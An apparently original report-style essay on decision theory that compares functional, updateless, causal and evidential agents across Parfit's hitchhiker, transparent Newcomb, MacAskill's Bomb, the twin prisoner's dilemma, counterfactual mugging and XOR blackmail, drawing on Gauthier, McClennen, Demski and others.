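LessWrong describes the connection an FDT agent needs, in which the traveller in the desert runs a model of his later decision procedure to find out whether he will pay. If the procedure returned "refuse", the model would too, and the driver would see the result in the traveller's face. A functional agent that updates can use the same connection, provided it doesn't hold its arrival in town fixed when it supposes that it refuses. Updateless CDT needs the traveller's policy to be a physical cause of his belief about whether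 he will pay. This is easier to arrange in the desert than in the transparent Newcomb problem, because the driver looks at the traveller himself rather than at a separate copy of his source code.

Updating evidential and causal agents refuse to pay whether or not the connection exists, but either might pay if it doubted that it was really in town. A man dying of thirst has some reason to wonder whether he is hallucinating the town. An evidential agent pays once the chance of such a mistake exceeds about 1 in 99,000, the same threshold as with the boxes because the payoffs match. A causal agent might instead wonder whether it is part of the traveller's own mental rehearsal of the scene in town. If it is, choosing to pay helps save the real traveller, whose life it presumably cares about as its own. But this requires the imagined traveller to have a point of view, which ordinary imagination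 probably doesn't provide.

### The promise and the debt

Some philosophers feel that the traveller should pay but that the agent should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because one description draws attention to the visible money and the other to death in the desert. They also note that refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life, whereas taking the extra thousand only outwits a predictor. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

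This conclusion counts equally against the intuition in favour of paying and the intuition in favour of two-boxing. To see how much the debt contributes to the intuition in favour of paying, suppose that the driver has no use for money. She asks for no promise and picks up only those travellers who, she predicts, will burn $1,000 when they reach town. The payoffs and every theory's verdict are unchanged. But if a reader who would gladly have paid the driver now feels inclined to keep the money, the debt explains why they were willing to pay.

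A philosopher who pays the driver out of gratitude and then takes both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem isn't inconsistent. The two problems are equivalent for an agent that cares only about the payoffs in the table, but a grateful traveller also cares about repaying the driver. The hitchhiker case supports one-boxing only for people who would still pay if they had made no promise and owed the driver nothing.

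The driver's motives also make the story easier to accept. Arbital points out that she acts for understandable reasons, unlike a rich stranger who runs odd experiments with boxes. That is a good reason to take the problem seriously, but it doesn't change the calculations.

### Constrained maximisation

Philosophers defended paying in cases like this before anyone had formulated FDT. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) begins with a story, adapted from David Hume, about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and the other's a week later, and both would do better by harvesting together than alone. The farmer with the early crops is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida. He has no reputation to protect and no particular feeling for his neighbour, so once the neighbour has helped him, returning the help would only make him worse off. The neighbour can see this, so he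 doesn't help.

Gauthier concludes that the farmer has misunderstood his reasons. To get help, the farmer has to give a sincere assurance, which he can do only if he expects to have sufficient reason to honour it. Gauthier therefore proposes that honouring an assurance is rational if, when the time comes, one expects to do better by honouring it than if one had given no assurance at all. The traveller easily meets this condition, since he loses $1,000 but would otherwise have died. He should pay even if he realises in town that the driver would have settled for $500, because offering more than he needed to still left him better off than making no offer.

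An obvious objection is that the traveller could weigh his reasons differently in the two places, giving most weight to the whole course of action in the desert and to the $1,000 in town. Gauthier replies that if the traveller knows in the desert that he will do this, he can't sincerely say that he will pay. Gauthier reaches the same verdict on the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a donor pays a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, sincerely intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin causes a day's illness, and the money will already be in the bank when it is time to drink. Kavka thinks that drinking it couldn't be rational, but Gauthier thinks that it is.

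In his earlier work, Gauthier called agents that limit themselves in this way constrained maximisers. A straight maximiser always chooses whatever will be best for it from then on. Sobel's *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (2020) examines Gauthier's arguments about which kind of agent does better if everyone is transparent, as Parfit's traveller is.

Under Gauthier's rule, the traveller can give up the thousand without being updateless. Once in town, he judges his assurance using everything he has learned, and compares his situation with the one he would be in if he had never given it. The rule doesn't require logical dependence either, because he imagines a change in the assurance rather than in the output of a decision function.

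The rule can give a different answer from an updateless theory. Suppose the traveller learns in town that a rescue helicopter was a few minutes behind the driver and would have taken him for free. Paying would then leave him $1,000 worse off than if he had never given the assurance, so Gauthier would count the assurance as foolish and let him keep the money. An updateless agent would choose the response to this news that was best as judged from the desert, so he would still pay if the driver turns away anyone who would make such an exception.

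Gauthier also treats threats differently from assurances. Someone who carries out a threat that has failed is worse off than if they had never made it, so carrying it out is irrational on his 1994 account. According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier's 1984 theory supposedly endorsed both cooperation and retaliation, while the later theory endorses only cooperation. The traveller's payment is not irrational in this way, because by the time he pays, his commitment has already saved him.

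Parfit accepts that the traveller would be better off being trustworthy, and that it would be rational for him to become so if he could, but argues that paying would still be irrational. He compares the traveller to a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that a robber's threats no longer work on him. Parfit thinks it is rational for the man to take the drug even though he then acts irrationally under its influence.

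Gauthier answers that an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating selects it. On his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go best, counting the acts it makes possible as well as those it selects. Both philosophers agree that a traveller who would pay is better off than one who wouldn't, so the story can't settle their disagreement.

### Resolute choice

The traveller faces what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls a dynamic choice problem, in which a series of choices serves someone badly although each one seems well suited to their concerns. One response is to plan around one's later self. A "sophisticated" traveller predicts that he will refuse to pay in town, so he rules out the plan of riding and then paying. If the driver will accept only an honest promise, the traveller stays in the desert. If a binding contract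 is available, he signs it, even at considerable cost.

The philosopher Edward McClennen recommends resolute choice instead. A resolute traveller adopts the plan of riding and paying, and in town he pays because that was the plan. McClennen thinks a plan should guide later choices only if the agent can defend it both when making it and when carrying it out. A plan that needs no contract saves resources that the agent values at both times. Once in town, the resolute traveller is better off than if he had also had to pay for a contract, or if he had never arrived.

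Once in town, the traveller can reply that he has arrived, whatever his plan was, and that only his $1,000 is now at stake. McClennen then has to explain why the comparison with other plans still matters, which is very close to the dispute between Gauthier and Parfit. Fumagalli lists Gauthier and McClennen among the critics who call standard rational choice theory self-defeating, because people who follow it satisfy their preferences less well than they might.

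### Moral obligation

Most people would probably say that the traveller should pay because he promised to. If keeping his word is worth more than $1,000 to him, paying has the higher expected utility under both evidential and causal decision theory, even once he is in town. He then knows in the desert that he will pay, and the driver picks him up.

Valuing honesty saves the traveller only if the fare is below the value he places on it. Suppose that keeping his word is worth $20,000 to him and the driver asks for $50,000. An updating traveller would keep the money once he reached town. He therefore can't sincerely promise to pay, and he dies, even though the bargain would have been worth $950,000 to him. A traveller who regards promises as binding whatever the fare avoids this, but he would also feel bound by a promise that proved ruinous.

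Arbital's discussion deals with the appeal to honesty by supposing a perfectly selfish agent. Gauthier likewise speaks of assurances rather than promises, to keep the moral force of promising out of his argument. Both are right to set morality aside if the question is what an agent that cares only about the stated payoffs should do. A conscience would change the traveller's payoffs, and an agent without one would still have to decide whether to pay.

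### A traveller who promised nothing

Gauthier and McClennen have an answer for the selfish agent, but it relies on a promise or plan he made in the desert. Suppose that the driver finds the traveller unconscious. She has a brain scanner that predicts, with 99% accuracy, whether he would pay $1,000 on waking up in town and learning what had happened. She takes him only if it predicts that he would pay. He then wakes up in town without having made any promise or plan.

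Paying is still the better policy, at −$10,990 against −$990,000 for not paying. An FDT agent pays, and so does an updateless causal agent, because the scanner examined the policy it already had. But Gauthier's test for assurances doesn't apply, since the traveller gave none, and he has no plan to be resolute about. Gauthier's broader principle might still favour paying, because the traveller's way of deliberating got him rescued.

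This version is closest to the transparent Newcomb problem, where an agent may know nothing about the predictor until it stands in front of the boxes. A defender of resolute choice could say that the traveller should carry out the plan he would have made if someone had woken him in the desert and asked. But he would then act on the policy he would have favoured before he knew he was safe, which is how an updateless agent chooses.

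## When the visible box is empty or holds a bomb

An agent that finds box B empty still has to choose between taking the $1,000 in box A and leaving with nothing, whereas a traveller whom the driver leaves in the desert has nothing more to decide. Under the full-box rule, the agent should take the money. Under the empty-box and both-cases rules, only agents that would leave it get rich.

### An empty box under the full-box rule

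Under the full-box rule, the agent's response to an empty box doesn't affect the prediction, so taking the $1,000 costs it nothing and is worth $10 on average. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the agent should two-box with certainty there.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) has the same result for a predictor of any accuracy p. An FDT agent expects p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, because when the predictor is wrong, box B is empty and the agent takes the $1,000. Evidential and causal agents also take the $1,000 when they see that box B is empty. An agent that refused it because it thought of itself as a one-boxer would lose $1,000 and gain nothing.

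An updateless agent can take the $1,000 when the box is empty only if the problem description leaves almost no doubt that the predictor follows the full-box rule. Suppose the agent one-boxes when the box is full, and that before looking it gave some small probability to the both-cases rule. A policy of refusing the $1,000 costs $10 on average under the full-box rule and gains $979,010 under the both-cases rule. By this report's own calculation, the agent should refuse the money if it gave the both-cases rule a probability above about 1 in 98,000. The threshold is the same if the alternative is the empty-box rule.

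### Rules that reward walking away

Under the empty-box rule, a functional agent that sees an empty box compares an expected $990,990 for one-boxing on empty with an expected $11,000 for two-boxing. So it leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing.

One-boxing is harder to accept when the box is empty than when it holds a million dollars. An agent that knows it would one-box on seeing an empty box also knows, when it sees one, that the predictor was wrong about it. It leaves the $1,000 in the other box even though it will gain nothing by doing so. This happens one time in a hundred, so the policy costs the agent $10 on average, and it raises the chance of getting the million from 1% to 99%.

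When they see that box B is empty, evidential and causal agents that update compare $1,000 with nothing and take the $1,000. Functional agents that hold the box's contents fixed do the same. The predictor foresees this and nearly always leaves box B empty for all of these agents.

The both-cases rule also requires the agent to leave the $1,000, and it causes trouble for a functional agent that chooses one output at a time. Suppose such an agent sees an empty box and is certain that it would two-box on a full one. One-boxing on the empty box can't satisfy the rule, which requires one-boxing in both situations, so the agent expects $10,010 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing. It would reason the same way in front of a full box. It has no reason to change either output alone, although changing both would raise its expected payoff to $990,000.

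So choosing whole policies can matter even in a problem with one agent, not just in the multi-agent dilemmas that Yudkowsky and Soares mention. An agent that gives even a 1 in 990 chance to one-boxing when it sees a full box will one-box when it sees an empty one, but choosing whole policies removes the problem altogether.

### An updating agent that cannot settle

A recomputed-box agent updates on what it sees but lets the box's contents vary with its output. It does whatever it firmly expects to do under the full-box rule, but the opposite of what it firmly expects under the empty-box rule. The following calculation is original to this report.

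Let c be the agent's credence, before it looks, that f(empty) is "one-box". The agent knows that it two-boxes on full, and the predictor errs 1% of the time whatever f(empty) is. The box can be empty for two reasons:

- The agent two-boxes on empty and the predictor was accurate, which has probability 0.99(1 − c).
- The agent one-boxes on empty and the predictor erred, which has probability 0.01c.

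When the agent sees the empty box, its probability that the predictor was accurate becomes r = 99(1 − c)/(99 − 98c). It then supposes each output without changing its view of the predictor:

- **One-box.** An accurate predictor fills the box, and the agent takes both boxes for $1,001,000. A predictor that errs leaves it empty, and the agent gets nothing. The expected payoff is $1,001,000r.
- **Two-box.** An accurate predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A predictor that errs fills it, and the agent gets $1,001,000. The expected payoff is $1,001,000 − $1,000,000r.

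One-boxing is better if r is greater than 1,001/2,001, which is just over 50%. This holds when c is below 98.999%.

| Credence in one-boxing before looking (c) | Probability that the predictor was accurate (r) | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.99% | $1,000,898 | $1,102 | One-box |
| 50% | 99% | $990,990 | $11,000 | One-box |
| 90% | 91.7% | $917,583 | $84,333 | One-box |
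| 99% | 50% | $500,500 | $501,000 | Two-box |
| 99.9% | 9.0% | $90,254 | $910,836 | Two-box |

To see where the 99% comes from, imagine 10,000 agents, of whom 9,900 would one-box on an empty box and 100 would two-box. The predictor is wrong about 99 of the one-boxers and right about 99 of the two-boxers, so 99 agents of each kind find the box empty. If more than 99% of agents are one-boxers, most empty boxes result from mistakes. An agent that thinks the predictor made a mistake, and that the same mistake would have filled the box for a two-boxer, prefers to be a two-boxer.

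An agent that is sure it will two-box therefore concludes that the predictor predicted its choice correctly and would have filled the box for a one-boxer, so it one-boxes. If it is instead sure it will one-box, it concludes that the predictor erred, and it two-boxes. Either way, the agent's reasoning leads it to do the opposite of what it expected. The threshold is the same under the both-cases rule for an agent that one-boxes when the box is full.

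Causal agents have a similar difficulty in Death in Damascus. A man in Damascus learns that Death, who predicts perfectly where people will be, is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. If he expects to stay, he concludes that Death will be in Damascus and that he should flee, but once he expects to flee, he concludes that Death will be in Aleppo and that he should stay. *Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith, 2021) attributes this instability to letting a causal agent recalculate after taking its own expected choice into account, and says it is ambiguous whether CDT requires this.

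Yudkowsky and Soares list four ways out for the man in Damascus, and a recomputed-box agent has the same four. It can deceive itself about what it will do, or revise its beliefs forever. It can also stop after some number of rounds, but then its choice depends on how many rounds it runs. An agent that starts with c at 50% and calculates once will one-box, and agents like it earn $990,990 on average. If it notices the result and calculates again, it two-boxes, and agents like it earn $11,000.

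The agent can instead settle on a credence that leaves it indifferent, and choose at random. Here it is indifferent when it is 98.999% confident, before it looks, that it would one-box on empty. If it does one-box that often, and the predictor can foresee each random choice with the usual accuracy, it earns about $981,200. That is $9,800 less than an agent that always one-boxes on empty, but its beliefs are stable.

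The agent is also unstable if the predictor's mistakes come from coin tosses instead of contrary readings. An agent that is almost certain it will one-box infers that a coin toss left the box empty. The coin would have left it empty for a two-boxer too, so the agent takes the $1,000, contrary to its own expectation. The threshold changes, and the agent two-boxes only if it gave two-boxing a chance below 1 in 98,000 before it looked.

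FDT doesn't have this problem, because its calculation doesn't use the agent's beliefs about what it will do. An FDT agent can be certain that it will one-box, infer that the predictor erred, and still one-box. The empty-box rule is therefore a better argument for updatelessness than the full-box rule. Under the full-box rule, an updating agent with ordinary doubts about itself also one-boxes and doesn't change its mind.

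### MacAskill's bomb

An agent that sees an empty box and still leaves the $1,000 loses very little. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) describes a case in which the agent would lose its life.

In his example, called Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to predict its choice. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left. If she predicted Left, she put nothing there. She was wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so it has no reputation to protect, no one else's welfare to consider, and no further predictions to face.

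According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left because if the agent's decision function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, so there would be no bomb and the agent would save $100. Evidential and causal agents take Right.

Taking Left is better by a huge margin if the agent evaluates policies in advance. Let D be the dollar value the agent puts on avoiding this death. An agent with the policy of taking Left meets a bomb with probability 10⁻²⁴, so its expected loss is D × 10⁻²⁴. An agent with the policy of taking Right when it sees a bomb almost always sees one, and pays $100. Right is the better policy only if D is greater than $100 × 10²⁴, or $10²⁶, which is roughly a trillion years of the world's present economic output. At the $1,000,000 that the hitchhiker put on his life, the expected loss from the policy of taking Left is a millionth of a trillionth of a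 dollar.

MacAskill doesn't dispute this arithmetic. He objects that the agent isn't running a tiny risk, because it sees the bomb and knows what will happen if it takes Left. His principle of Guaranteed Payoffs says that an agent that is certain what state the world is in, and certain of each act's outcome, should choose the act with the best outcome. One reply is that nobody should be completely certain of anything they observe. MacAskill answers that evidence gets probability 1, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

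### What the simulation saw

MacAskill doesn't say what the predictor showed her simulation. One of the commenters on his essay points out that the answer matters.

Suppose the simulated agent saw no bomb. The predictor then learned what the agent does when Left is empty, and the agent's response to a bomb did not affect her prediction. Any sensible agent takes an empty Left box for free, so a bomb can only be there because the predictor made a mistake, and an FDT agent who sees one pays $100 for Right. This version is like seeing an empty box under the full-box rule, and every theory leads to the same choice.

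Suppose instead that the simulated agent saw the bomb and the note, as MacAskill's objection requires. The prediction now depends on what the agent does after seeing them, just as it depends on what the agent does after seeing an empty box under the empty-box rule, so FDT recommends Left.

Recomputed-box updating is unstable here too. Suppose the agent values its life at $1,000,000 and would take Left if it saw no bomb. After seeing the bomb, it prefers Left only if it is more than about 99.99% sure that it will take Right. (This calculation and the next are original to this report.) The agent starts to take Left because it is confident that the predictor correctly expected it to take Right, but once it notices that it is taking Left, it has good reason to doubt this and stop.

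Stuart Armstrong, another commenter, recommends Left in the second version for a different reason. He says that an agent looking at the bomb is almost certainly the simulation, so it is in no danger and can save the real agent $100. But this is true only of an agent that would take Left, which sees the bomb once as a simulation and almost never in reality. An agent that would take Right sees the bomb once as a simulation and then, almost always, again in reality, so its chance of being real is about 50%. If it reasons causally, it takes Right, because taking Left would be about as likely to burn it to death as to save someone $100. Doubt about being a simulation can therefore keep an agent choosing Left, but it won't make a causal agent switch from Right to Left.

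This argument doesn't work for a selfish agent. The commenter who raised the ambiguity thinks that Right is intuitively correct for such an agent, and that updateless theories can't produce that answer. Someone replied that even a selfish person would commit to Left before opening his eyes. The commenter answered that he had made no such commitment, and that he didn't see how to refute a person who took Right for that reason without showing something wrong with selfish values.

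Armstrong recommends Right if the predictor ran no simulation. FDT recommends Left whenever the prediction depends logically on the agent's response to the bomb, whether or not the predictor ran a simulation.

### Whether Guaranteed Payoffs settles the matter

In several replies to MacAskill, critics point out that his principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, also rules out paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. Once in town, the traveller is certain that he is safe and that paying will cost him money. One-boxing when the million is visible also violates the principle. Anyone who defends either choice has already rejected Guaranteed Payoffs, so MacAskill can't use it to persuade them to take Right.

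However, the example is stronger than the principle. A person can pay the driver, reject Guaranteed Payoffs, and still think that taking Left is mad, because the two sacrifices differ. Almost every traveller who pays in town is alive because he is the kind of person who pays, whereas the predictor misjudged every agent that takes Left with the bomb in view, and those agents' willingness to take Left only gets them killed.

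Gauthier's test for assurances also separates the two cases. The traveller passes it, but an agent about to burn in Bomb fails it, because the agent is far worse off than if it had never been disposed to take Left. Bomb is closer to a failed threat. The disposition was worth having because it would probably prevent the situation, but the situation has arisen anyway. One commenter compares this to nuclear deterrence, where a country that always did what was best from then on would never strike back, and so could not deter an attack.

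Vaniver, who edited a related paper on FDT, offers a bet in which the sacrifice also comes after the bad news. A good predictor offers to toss a fair coin. If the agent wins, the predictor owes it two dollars, and if the agent loses, it owes the predictor one. The agent can walk away after losing, but the predictor pays after a win only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after a loss. An agent that would pay gains 50 cents per toss on average, while an agent that follows Guaranteed Payoffs gains nothing. As in Bomb, an agent that has already lost gets nothing in return for its sacrifice, but many people would still call the bet sensible.

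His other comparison is weaker. He likens MacAskill's objection to calling people fools for boarding a plane that later crashed. But the passengers boarded without knowing it would crash, while the agent in Bomb takes Left after seeing the bomb.

### Judging the choice from before the prediction

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), like *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), defends FDT against MacAskill. It relies on the logical dependence between the prediction and the agent's decision procedure. But an agent can accept this dependence and still take Right. A fixed-box agent does so because it discards every possibility in which Left is empty. A defence of Left also has to explain why the agent should count possibilities it knows are not actual.

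In his comments on MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski argues that a good decision procedure is one that does best in expectation under the probabilities that define the problem. Those probabilities include the predictor's error rate, and under them choosing Left does best. He compares the objection to a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and then calls the bet irrational. The agent facing the bomb has been similarly unlucky, which doesn't show that its policy was poor.

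Demski also thinks a decision problem should come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's construction, and that agents should be judged on how they do across the whole construction. An agent that takes Left hardly ever meets a bomb. If the story had no predictor and said only that Left holds a bomb and Right costs $100, FDT would recommend Right. FDT treats the two stories as very different problems, although CDT and EDT treat them as the same one.

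MacAskill responds to a version of this defence, which Demski raised in comments on a draft, with an example about sandwiches. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado to hummus, then tasted both and found that they prefer hummus. He argues that, judged by their earlier beliefs, they should choose avocado, which is absurd. This argument fails because the earlier beliefs allow for the possibility of liking hummus better, so the best policy according to those beliefs is to taste both and choose the one they like more. Updateless agents respond to evidence in the ordinary way unless something else depends on how they would respond.

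A better rejoinder is that the gambler has no choice left to make. He has already lost his stake and can only ask whether the bet was wise, whereas the agent in Bomb can still pay $100 and live. Demski's standard is a way to choose the best policy, and MacAskill can agree with him about which policy that is. But the standard supports taking Left only if the best policy also determines the right act, which MacAskill denies. He would judge dispositions and acts separately, so the best disposition may lead to wrong acts.

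### How much the horror of the example proves

One commenter suggests that the revulsion at taking Left may come partly from a general inability to reason about tiny chances of terrible outcomes. He imagines a button that pays $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning the person who presses it to death. He thinks most people wouldn't press it, although they take far greater risks for less. He suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and, optionally, making the predictor less accurate.

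With a 1% error rate, the policy of taking Left then costs $10 on average, and the policy of taking Right when the fine is visible costs $99. Left is still the better policy, but many people would rather pay $100 than a $1,000 fine that they can see in the box. MacAskill's objection therefore still applies in this milder version, where nobody gets hurt.

The error rate is a more serious problem for the example. Another commenter agrees that the agent should take Right, since it has probably been misinformed about the predictor. A forged note, a cruel predictor or a practical joke is far more likely than an event with a probability of 10⁻²⁴.

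This can change the updateless verdict too. Suppose that, before seeing anything, the agent assigns probability z to the bomb being there regardless of what it would do. The policy of taking Left then costs it about z × D, and the policy of taking Right costs $100. If the agent values its life at $1,000,000, Right is the better policy once z exceeds 1 in 10,000. At $10,000,000, the threshold is 1 in 100,000. (This calculation is also original to this report.) Few people could honestly claim to trust a stranger's account of a dead predictor enough to put z below these thresholds, so even an updateless person who came across these boxes in real life should probably pay the $100.

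MacAskill can stipulate that the agent has no such doubts, and then FDT recommends Left again. But people formed their intuitions about visible bombs in a world where a bomb in a box is there whatever they decide, so those intuitions are weaker evidence about what an agent should do when it is certain it faces a nearly perfect predictor.

### What each answer costs

A defender of Left has to accept that the agent dies in agony to follow a policy that benefits nobody in the story. Pointing to the trillion trillion agents who each save $100 doesn't help much, because MacAskill's universe contains only one agent, who faces the bomb. The defender has to say that possibilities the agent knows to be false still affect what it should do.

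Someone who defends taking Right has to accept paying $100 in practically every case where an agent disposed to take Left pays nothing. Before the predictor made her prediction, they would have paid $99 to become that kind of agent. If they rely on Guaranteed Payoffs, they also have to refuse to pay the driver once they reach town, and take both boxes even when they can see the million.

Gauthier's test avoids those two consequences, since it lets a person pay the driver, one-box on a full box and still take Right. But under the empty-box rule, leaving the $1,000 is also a sacrifice that brings the agent nothing once the box is empty, so a person who follows the test takes the money. The predictor expects this, and such people earn $11,000 on average, while an updateless agent earns $990,990.

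## Problems that separate logical dependence from updatelessness

An agent that sees the million may still leave the thousand because it treats the box's contents as depending on its decision function, or because it judges the choice by the beliefs it held before it looked. Either reason can be enough, so the transparent Newcomb problem doesn't separate their effects. Three other problems do: a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, a bet on a coin that has already landed, and a blackmailer's letter.

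In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) treat the two ideas as separate insights. An agent can choose a policy instead of an act, and it can imagine its algorithm returning a different output instead of its body moving differently. They argue that choosing a policy corrects some of CDT's mistakes, but that an agent must also reason about its algorithm to avoid the rest. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, combines the two insights.

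### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Two agents sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They know they reason the same way, but neither can affect what the other does. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

A causal agent holds its twin's choice fixed, so defecting looks $1,000 better whatever the twin chooses, just as two-boxing looks $1,000 better when the box is opaque. The agent and its twin both defect, and each leaves with $1,000. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem have the same structure.

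An evidential agent cooperates because its own cooperation is strong evidence that its twin will cooperate. A functional agent cooperates because both twins run the same decision function, so it reasons that if the function returned "defect", both would defect. Neither agent has observed anything relevant, so it makes no difference whether they update.

Updateless CDT one-boxes when the box is opaque, but according to MacDermott and colleagues it defects against its twin, because neither twin's policy physically causes the other's. Updatelessness can't substitute for logical dependence in this case.

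A CDT agent's choices can depend on timing in a way that is hard to defend. Soares and Fallenstein describe a CDT agent that is about to be copied and will then play against its copy. Before the copying, it would rewrite itself to cooperate, because that would cause both it and its copy to cooperate. If it misses that chance and gets another after the copying, it declines, because it thinks the rewrite would now change only one of them. Yet its preferences haven't changed, and its copy would respond to the second chance exactly as it does.

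A blackmail problem shows the same weakness in a case where the agent observes something before it acts. A researcher can release a virus that will cost a wealthy AI system and the researcher $150 million each, unless the system pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher reads the system's source code and releases the virus only if confident that the system will pay. Once the virus is out, an updating causal agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. An updateless causal agent and an FDT agent both refuse, because a policy of refusing keeps the researcher from releasing the virus. But if the researcher reads an old copy of the source code, the agent's present policy has no physical effect on the prediction, so the updateless causal agent pays, while the FDT agent still refuses.

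Soares and Fallenstein think it sensible to cooperate even with an imperfect twin that makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time. With the payoffs above, cooperating is then worth $900,000 on average and defecting $101,000. Cooperating is worth more as long as the choices match more than 50.05% of the time.

For a functional agent, however, the match must come from a shared computation, and nobody has worked out how similar two computations have to be. According to the July 2026 essay *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, even solving the problem of how to imagine a function giving a different output would produce an agent that reliably cooperates only with agents that have exactly the same source code. Evidential agents have an easier task because they need only estimate a correlation. Abram Demski takes this approach in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021),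 a conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asks how strongly two decisions correlate, and how much more strongly they would correlate if the agent forgot some of what it knows.

### Counterfactual mugging

In the twin problem, an agent needs to account for the logical dependence between its choice and its twin's, but it has no observation to update on. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes a case where the choice depends on how the agent treats its observation. A perfectly honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains the arrangement and asks for the $100.

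Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and one of refusing is worth $0. But the agent first hears of the game after the toss, so it can't commit to paying beforehand. Nesov also stipulates that the agent will never meet Omega again and that paying changes nothing else in reality.

Evidential and causal agents that update know that the coin landed tails. For them, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so they refuse.

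A functional agent that updates also refuses to pay, whichever order it reasons in. Let f(tails) be its decision function's output on seeing tails. A fixed-box agent considers only tails, because that is what it sees. A recomputed-box agent lets everything that depends on its output vary, so if it supposes that f(tails) is "pay", Omega's prediction changes. But the coin still shows tails, and on tails the prediction earns the agent nothing. So both agents compare −$100 for paying with $0 for refusing.

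A recomputed-box agent can one-box even when it sees the million, because the box's contents depend on what its function returns. The coin toss doesn't depend on the function's output, so the agent can't reason that the coin would have landed heads if its function had returned "pay". To pay Omega, an agent has to give weight to the coin landing heads, even though it knows that didn't happen and no output of its function could have made it happen. An updateless agent gives weight to that possibility, but logical dependence alone provides no reason to.

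Two sources disagree about how timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT, answers counterfactual mugging. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* says its answer is undefined, while the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* says it refuses to pay. The exchange seems right, because a timeless agent updates, and a functional agent that updates refuses to pay Omega however it updates.

With a small change to the game, logical dependence is enough to justify paying. Suppose that Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would also have paid on the other side. An agent that knows it will treat heads and tails alike can update on tails and still pay. If its function returns "pay" on tails, it also returns "pay" on heads, so the agent gets $10,000 for its $100, a net gain of $9,900. Its output now affects what it receives on the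 side where the coin actually landed. If Omega asked for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, the agent could no longer assume that it would treat the two sides alike, and the argument would no longer hold.

A causal agent could also pay because it is unsure whether it is a simulation. If Omega simulates the agent's response to tails whenever the coin lands heads, a simulated agent that pays earns its real counterpart $10,000. An agent that cares about its counterpart's money should pay if its chance of being the simulation is above 1 in 101. Nesov's stipulation that paying changes nothing else in reality seems meant to rule this out.

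*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a card game that is equivalent to counterfactual mugging but does not involve Omega, which makes the problem seem less contrived. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoff rewards him for stating his true belief.

If Alice draws a low card and shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if Bob knows that she always shows low cards, he will be sure that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 on every high card, or 50 cents a game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 50%, and she loses only 25 cents a game. So when Alice has a low card, she should accept a loss of 25 cents that she could avoid by showing it. An updateless Alice can keep the card hidden, but an Alice who updates shows it, because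 it is already low and nothing she decides could have made it high.

Updateless agents have their own difficulty because their choices depend on what they expected beforehand. One commenter on Nesov's post imagines No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Paying Omega is then the best policy only if the agent initially saw less than about a 33% chance of meeting No-mega instead. Most people have never assigned a probability to meeting either one. An agent already facing Omega can't dismiss No-mega without updating. *Embedded Agency* makes the more general point that UDT only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

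### XOR blackmail

Counterfactual mugging makes updating look expensive for every kind of agent. A letter about termites makes it expensive mainly for evidential ones. In the version by Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these holds:

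- the house has no termites, and she will pay;
- the house has termites, and she will not pay.

The letter explains this rule and asks for the money. (XOR is short for "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.)

Suppose 1,000 agents face this predictor and ten of their houses have termites. If all the agents would pay, the 990 with sound houses receive the letter and pay $1,000 each. If all would refuse, only the ten with termites receive it, and nobody pays. Ten houses have termites either way, so a policy of paying achieves nothing except changing who gets the letter.

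An evidential agent who updates pays anyway. Given the letter, paying means that she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing means that she has termites and loses $1,000,000. This holds even if she is nearly sure what she will do, so knowing her own inclinations doesn't change her choice unless she gives paying a probability of zero.

Soares and Fallenstein gave the first version of the problem, with a stock-trading agent in place of the householder. The agent assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the payment demanded in the letter is $100 million. An agent that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one that would refuse.

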